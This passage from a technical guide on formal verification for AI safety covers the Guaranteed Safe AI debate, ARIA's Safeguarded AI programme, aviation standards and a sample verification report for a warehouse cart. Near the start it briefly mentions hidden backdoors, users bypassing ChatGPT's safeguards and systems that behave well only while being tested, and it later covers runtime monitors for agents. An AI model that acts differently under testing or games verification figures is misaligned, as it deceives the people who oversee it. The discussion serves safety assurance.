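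Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this by pointing to the weaknesses of testing. Testers can miss a serious fault, and someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without its trigger. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles are good evidence about a self-driving car only while traffic stays the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare present-day AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

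These are good reasons to distrust a safety claim based on tests alone, but they don't show that a proof is better, because the assumption-doubt inequality also applies to proofs. Tests support a safety claim on the assumption that future conditions resemble the test, and proofs on the assumption that the world model includes everything that matters. Guaranteed safe AI is an improvement only if people can make the doubt about the world model small.

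### The objection that no adequate model exists

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs can't support an overall claim of safety, at least not soon and not for the threats that matter most. For example, engineers used a verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, and showed that bugs would not make the software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a broken transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

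Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't clear whose minds the model should include.

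Martinez Suñe, who defends the proposal, objects to Dickson's description of its goal as a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This correction is right, but the difficulty remains, because a probability calculated from a bad model is no more reliable than a proof based on one.

A stronger reply is that the model need not be accurate as long as it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. The engineers can do this for the cart by widening a range, but it is much less clear how to do it for people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, asks what a sound overestimate of human psychology would look like. A model in which any message might provoke any reaction would be sound, but no useful chatbot could pass a check against it. Another critic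 in that discussion thinks it is laughable to expect conservative models that are both sound and useful.

One can also narrow the question. A reader replying to Dickson points out that a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens would be valuable, and that proving this doesn't require simulating bodies. But the guarantee then depends on the list of pathogens. A dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass, much as the empty list passed the sorting specification.

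In a comment under Dickson's essay, Omohundro wants engineers to design systems that can be verified, starting with the software, cryptography and hardware that an AI might attack. Another commenter agrees that one can prove what a program will do, but argues that one cannot prove it will never harm anything else. A sequence of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof that ruled this out would need a model of every system the program might reach.

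The replies give good reasons to prove that a component resists attack or stays within fixed bounds, where engineers can describe most of the relevant environment. But given this objection, they don't yet show how to prove that a general AI system has no harmful effects on the world.

Dickson doubted that progress in AI would do much for verification-based models before it was too late. Since 2024, Anthropic and its partner Theorem have shown that language models can do software verification work that used to take experts years. But those proofs needed a model of a processor and an operating system, not of a person or a city, so Dickson's main objection stands.

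Methods for verifying AI agents' plans have a similar limit. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that no method was at once sound, complete, scalable, tied to real meanings and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Only runtime monitoring had reached production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

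### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers argue that verification of AI must fail for purely logical reasons. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers a string x that records an AI system's input, its output and the policy the output must follow. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

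Hasan's theorem concerns any fixed, sound system of proof that is expressive enough to state such facts. Above some threshold n, the system can never prove the combined statement "x follows the policy and has complexity above n". The argument is short:

1. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for arbitrarily large n.
2. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the x in it.
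3. That program needs little more than the number n, so its length grows only with the logarithm of n.
4. For large n, the program is shorter than n, so x has complexity below n. This contradicts what the system proved.

Hasan's theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that high complexity cannot be proved even on its own. Compliance alone may still be easy to prove, so the theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. For example, a policy might require every offset in a log to lie between −1 and 1. A log of a million random offsets has very high complexity, but a program can check it by reading one number after another. A fixed verifier can likewise certify all compliant cases, however complex, under any policy that a program can decide for each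 case.

Older results set limits on verification. The best known is that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Omohundro answers that engineers need to verify only the programs they design for the purpose, not every possible program. For ReLU networks with the usual specifications, complete verifiers already exist, and the obstacle is computing time.

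NIST (2026), the US standards agency, uses a proof modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The advice is sensible, but the case for it doesn't depend on incompleteness. Even with a complete proof, the cart needs a monitor because its tyres wear.

### Safeguarded AI and the turn to software

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Dalrymple founded the programme and is now its technical adviser. The plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

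The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so it made less sense to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which sets out the plan, the current director, Ammann, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

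The stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not a concession to critics like Dickson. Still, the programme has begun with software, where the critics' objection is weakest, and energy grids, transport and medical devices remain later goals. Software also has a precedent in an earlier US military programme, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

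As proofs become easier to produce and AI agents write more of them, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in use. The programme spends part of its budget on these problems.

Security specialists give this kind of work a fairly high priority. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing information about incidents and controlling what AI agents may do. That ranking applies to mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission,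 not to proofs that a system is safe in general. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations.

Keystone, an ARIA-funded project, is an example of the narrower aim. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone's goal as software for running large language models, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Many customers' requests can share one graphics processor, so a fault might expose one customer's data to another or shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on. A proof could rule out such faults in the serving software, but it would not show whether the model's answers are true or harmless.

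## Writing the verification report

The manager who approves the warehouse cart will probably never read its proof, only a report about it. A good report lets another engineer repeat the check and reach the same verdict. It also lets someone who finds a modified cart a year later work out whether the guarantee still applies.

### What the report has to contain

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
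|---|---|---|
| Component | File hash, number format, runtime software, hardware | The proof may concern a different version |
| Specification | The formula and the same statement in words | Readers can compare it with what they need |
| Environment model | The equations and the conditions in which they apply | Outside those conditions, the proof may not apply |
| Assumptions | Each one, with its evidence | One false assumption can undo the guarantee |
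| Verifier | Version, libraries, solver, settings, time limit | Engineers can look up bugs that surface later |
| Certificate | The file, the checker and the checker's result | Others can confirm the verdict without trusting the verifier |
| Trusted base | Everything that no checker has confirmed | Undetected errors are most likely there |
| Margin | The proved bound and every deduction from it | It limits how much change the proof can absorb |
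| Confidence | The level, the statistical method, the amount of data and the rule for stopping | A confidence level means little without them |
| Re-verification | The changes that cancel each part of the evidence | Systems change after approval |

A file hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the faulty export described earlier would not match the report. The report must give two hashes for the cart, because the verifier examined the original network and the cart runs an 8-bit version. It must also give the bound of 0.04 that connects the two networks. Engineers should compute the second hash from the file on the cart itself, since the copy on their own computer may differ.

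A hash doesn't identify the software and hardware that run the file, and these can change the results. Under the 2024 machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applicants should list the differences between the platform that trained a model and the one on which they verify the finished version, and assess how those differences could affect the model's behaviour. They can skip this step if they verify all the model's properties on the final hardware.

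Giving the specification in both symbols and words helps readers find mistakes. In the ACAS Xu example with the heading in degrees, the words "the intruder flies almost straight at the ownship" would appear beside a number too large to be a heading in radians. The report should also name important things that the specification leaves out. The cart's specification doesn't mention people in the lane. It also doesn't require the cart to arrive anywhere, so a cart that never moved would satisfy it.

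The report should state whether the engineers derived each assumption, measured it or judged it to be true. The cart's report has a derived Lipschitz constant, measured errors at grid points, and a judgement that the remaining doubt is at most 1%. A reader with time to question only one should probably question the judgement.

Readers can't tell much from a verifier's name about how it reached a verdict. In the 2025 network verification contest, for example, NNV used different sequences of methods for different benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore list the hardware and external licences for each tool, and for most tools the exact version of the source code. A supplier's report should include these details and name the method behind each verdict. Engineers may try many settings until one produces a proof, because a single proof from a sound verifier is enough. They should still report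 how many candidate networks they submitted, since each false property they submit is another chance for a faulty verifier to return "holds".

A certificate can reduce the evidence needed about the verifier. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. A tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but it needs approval if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked outputs.

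### Reporting proved, violated and unknown cases

Many reports cover a long list of properties, such as local robustness around each of 1,000 images. Suppose the verifier proves 820 of them, finds counterexamples to 60 and returns "unknown" for 120. "82% verified" is accurate, but it is only a lower bound on the share of properties that hold, which could be as high as 94% if every unknown property is true. The report should give all three counts and the range from 82% to 94%.

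Leaving out the unknown cases and dividing 820 by 880 gives 93%, which is a fair estimate only if the unknown properties are true as often as the others. Many of them may be only just true or only just false, and the counts don't show which kind is more common.

If the 1,000 images are a random sample from a larger collection, the range for the whole collection is wider. At 95% confidence, it runs from just under 80% to just over 95%. If the engineers picked the images by hand, the results apply only to those images.

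**Timeouts.** The number of unknown cases depends on how long the verifier runs. In the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for six one-hour cases or 100 cases of 3.6 minutes. Suppose the engineers give the 120 unknown properties another hour each, and the verifier proves 60 and refutes 20. The range then narrows to between 88% and 92%. If the verifier is sound and its counterexamples are valid, the new range always lies within the old one, so a short time limit can widen the reported range without making it incorrect.

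**Dropped cases.** Suppose the engineers actually started with 1,200 properties, and the verifier ran out of memory on 200 of them. The report should count these as unknown, which makes the range 68% to 95%. If it leaves them out, the range still looks like 82% to 94%. Tools also differ in which cases they attempt. CORA entered nine of the 2025 contest's 25 benchmarks and nnenum entered twelve, so percentages for different tools may cover different problems.

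Excluding a case can be justified. In the 2026 software verification contest, the organisers froze the list of tasks about two weeks before the end of the training phase. Beyer and Strejček explain that teams could still challenge tasks after seeing the results, and that the organisers voided any task they then changed, leaving it out of the scores. This is fair because the rule applies to every tool and readers know about it, neither of which is true when a supplier quietly removes difficult properties from its own list.

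Anyone who writes the properties can make them easier to prove. Shrinking the radius of the region around each image raises the share of images with a proof without changing the network, and at a radius of zero, each proof covers a single image. The report should include the size of the regions, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results. It should also include how much of the operating range the regions cover together, which can be very little, as it was for ACAS Xu.

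### Share proved, probability of failure and confidence

Suppose each of the 1,000 properties covers one box of a system's operating range, and the system can fail only inside a box without a proof. The engineers log 1,000 independent trips, a number they fixed in advance, and find that 10 trips enter such a box. The Clopper–Pearson method used for the wheel slips then gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the chance that a trip enters one. The report would contain three percentages:

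- The verifier proved the property for 82% of the boxes.
- The probability of failure is at most 2.1% per trip.
- The confidence in that limit is 99%.

The limit on the probability of failure depends on how often the system enters unproved boxes, which only data about its use can show. If 400 of the logged trips had entered unproved boxes, the share of boxes with a proof would still be 82%, but the limit would be 44%.

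Confidence is also easy to mistake for safety. EASA's guidance asks for a bound on how much worse a trained model might perform in operation than in training, and the bound has two separate parts:

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the limit on the gap between the two error rates, and 1 − δ is the confidence, taken over the possible training sets. The guidance gives one formula for ε, based on the number of training examples and the model's *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns that type of model can fit. With 100,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10,000, the formula limits the gap to about 55 percentage points, whether the confidence is 99% or 99.9999%. Someone could therefore advertise "99.9999% confidence" in a bound that is almost useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests that applicants use a large separate test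 set in the meantime.

### Rewriting misleading claims

"The cart is provably safe" is too broad, because the proof shows only that the cart stays in its lane under stated conditions. A better statement is "If the wheels don't slip and the listed assumptions hold, the cart stays within 0.97 of the centre of its lane, whose edges are at 1. The proof does not cover collisions with people or objects in the lane."

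Readers could take "the network is 99% verified" to mean a share of properties, a probability of correct behaviour or a confidence level. If the engineers mean a share of properties, they could write: "We tested robustness around 1,000 randomly chosen images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3% of full brightness. The verifier proved 990 properties, refuted 4 and left 6 undecided after five minutes each." A reader can then work out that between 99.0% and 99.6% of these properties hold.

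"No counterexample found" could describe a complete proof or a ten-second search. If the verifier returned "holds", the report should say so. If it returned "unknown", the engineers could write: "A search from 1,000 starting points found no violation. The verifier returned 'unknown' after one hour, so we do not know whether the property holds."

Random testing supports a somewhat stronger statement. If 1,000 independent, uniformly random inputs all satisfy the property, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the property fails on less than 0.3% of the region. A gradient-based search doesn't give this bound, because its inputs are neither random nor independent. Even with random inputs, the remaining 0.3% could contain a serious failure, such as the counterexample planted earlier with three neurons.

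### Which changes require a new check

Each part of the cart's evidence depends on different facts, so most changes cancel only some of it.

| Change | What to repeat | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | Proof, 8-bit bound, road tests | Grid tests if they cover the new steering commands, and the slip log if the cart drives in much the same way |
| New runtime software or processor | Comparison of the integer results, tests of timing | Proof, grid tests and slip log if the results and timing match |
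| New tyres, heavier load or different floor | Grid tests, slip log, road tests | Proof for the original model, 8-bit bound |
| Narrower lane | Comparison of the new edge with 0.97 | Proof if the new edge is at 0.97 or beyond |
| Bug found in the verifier | Any result without a certificate | Results whose certificates passed a separate checker |

Engineers can use the remaining margin to decide how much work a change requires. Suppose new tyres raise the limit on model error from 0.03 to 0.05. The cart then stays within 0.94 + 0.05 = 0.99 of the centre, so it remains in its lane with a margin of 0.01 and needs no new proof. If the limit rises to 0.07, the total is 1.01 and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers should update the margin in the report after every change, because two changes that each use 0.02 of a 0.03 margin would each pass if checked separately but together exceed it.

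Aviation already requires this kind of review. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under EASA's approach, any change to the platform that runs a model requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess. EASA also warns in its guidance that engineers who use test results to improve a model may need a new, independent test set, for the same reason that the cart's engineers cannot use the same data to choose a policy and certify it.

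Some changes happen without the owner's knowledge, such as the updates to large AI models that Lee and colleagues describe. If the component runs on the owner's machine, a simple precaution is to compare its hash with the one in the report at every start and refuse to run it if they differ. If it runs on a supplier's servers, the owner can't make this comparison and has to rely on a contract or repeated tests.

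### What standards and guidance ask for

No standard described here prescribes the whole report, but four documents cover large parts of it. Three come from aviation and do not bind the operator of a warehouse cart, though they are still useful because aviation regulators have thought about this problem longer than most.

**ISO/IEC 24029-2** (ISO/IEC, 2023) is the most general of the four. It is a 23-page international standard on selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. Its table of contents starts with the *domain*, the set of inputs that a proof covers, and then lists four types of property. Stability is whether an output stays the same across the domain, and sensitivity is how much it changes. Relevance is how much each input affects the result. Reachability concerns behaviour over several steps, so it is the closest to the cart's property.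 Each type has a criterion for judging the result, which helps an evaluator separate the mathematical statement from the decision about what is good enough.

**DO-333.** Aircraft software usually has to meet DO-178C, a standard that is stricter for software whose failure could cause more harm. In 2011, the US standards body RTCA published DO-333, the DO-178C supplement on formal methods. It allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. To do so, they must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the method's soundness, and describe and justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

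These demands match much of the list at the start of this section, but DO-333 was written for conventional programs. Under DO-178C, for example, developers measure how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this measure is nearly meaningless for a neural network, because a single test can reach 100% coverage.

EASA's current guidance for machine learning is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. It describes formal methods as promising for showing that a trained model is robust in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. EASA expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary to show that converting or compressing the model has not damaged its properties. The cart's bound of 0.04 is evidence of this second kind. The guidance also requires version control for the data and the tools that processed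 it, and it excludes systems that keep learning in operation.

One project has tested how formal methods could satisfy this guidance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used formal methods to assess a neural network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. The network estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. It supports maintenance on the ground and does not control aircraft in flight.

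EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still moving towards such requirements. A proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's download page still labels it a proposal.

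**The SAE/EUROCAE standard.** SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a process for the learned part of a system, while DO-178C and its supplements still apply to the software that runs that part. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B. Many network controllers fall outside this version because they learn by trial and error.

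In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

Regulators don't fully agree on what the evidence should cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how the deployed product performs. The FAA expects evidence that the deployed system meets requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence in its output and sensitivity to small changes in input. A proof about the exact file on the aircraft would fit this approach well, but a proof about an earlier version of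 the network would need a further argument that the result applies to the deployed version.

| Document | What it contributes to a verification report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Types of robustness property and criteria for judging them | Published in August 2023, current |
| DO-333 | A precise notation, a sound method and justified assumptions | Published in 2011, in use with DO-178C |
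| EASA concept paper | Checks after conversion, platform differences and version control | Issue 02 is current guidance, Issue 03 is a proposal |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | A development process for the learned part | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

An engineer who needs a report today can use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to describe the property and DO-333 as a model for presenting the proof. The EASA paper helps with the step from the trained network to the running one. Claiming compliance with ARP6983 / ED-324 would be premature because its text can still change.

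### A sample report for the cart

The file names, hashes, version numbers and load in this example are invented. The other figures come from the cart's proof, tests and logs.

| Verification report | Warehouse cart, lane-keeping network |
|---|---|
| **Main result** | Without wheel slip, the cart stays within 0.97 of the centre of its lane, whose edges are at −1 and 1. This holds under the assumptions below. |
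| **Not covered** | People or objects in the lane; reaching the destination; steps in which the wheels slip |
| **Component** | Original network: lane.onnx, hash 4e1b…c07d. Deployed network: lane8.bin, hash a932…51fe, 8-bit integers, runtime 2.3, processor board C |
| **Specification** | If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 at the start, then −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 at every later step. In words: a cart that starts in its lane never leaves it. |
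| **Environment model** | Function f, version 4, for offsets from −1 to 1 and every steering command the network can give; dry, level floor; load of 100 kg |
| **Verdict** | Holds for the original network under f. Each step ends within 0.90 of the centre. |
| **Remaining margin** | 0.10 − 0.04 for 8-bit arithmetic − 0.03 for model error = **0.03** |
| **Verifier** | Version 5.1, splitting on neurons, one-hour limit; solver version 12.0 |
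| **Certificate** | Two proof trees, one for each edge of the lane. A separate checker accepted both, using exact fractions. The 0.04 bound has no certificate. |
| **Assumptions and evidence** | Model error is at most 0.03: grid tests and a Lipschitz constant derived from the mechanics. The sensor reports the true offset: comparison with a second sensor. The program computes the 8-bit network correctly: repeated calculations on another machine. |
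| **Trusted base** | Certificate checker, program that encodes the network and f, tool that computed the 0.04 bound, compiler, runtime, processor |
| **Wheel slip** | 2 slips in 1,000 trips, a number fixed in advance. At most 9% chance of a slip per ten-trip shift, at 99% confidence, if trips are independent |
| **Road tests** | 3,000 trips without leaving the lane. At most 1% chance of leaving it per shift, at 95% confidence, for independent trips like those tested |
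| **Limit from the proof and slip log** | At most 10% chance of leaving the lane per shift: 9% for slips, at 99% confidence, plus 1% for doubt about the other assumptions, which is the engineers' judgement |
| **Monitor** | Stops the cart if the predicted and observed offsets differ by more than 0.02. It cannot prevent every departure caused by a sudden slip. |
| **Check again after** | Any change to the weights, runtime, processor, tyres, load, floor or lane width; any monitor alarm; any reported bug in the trusted base |
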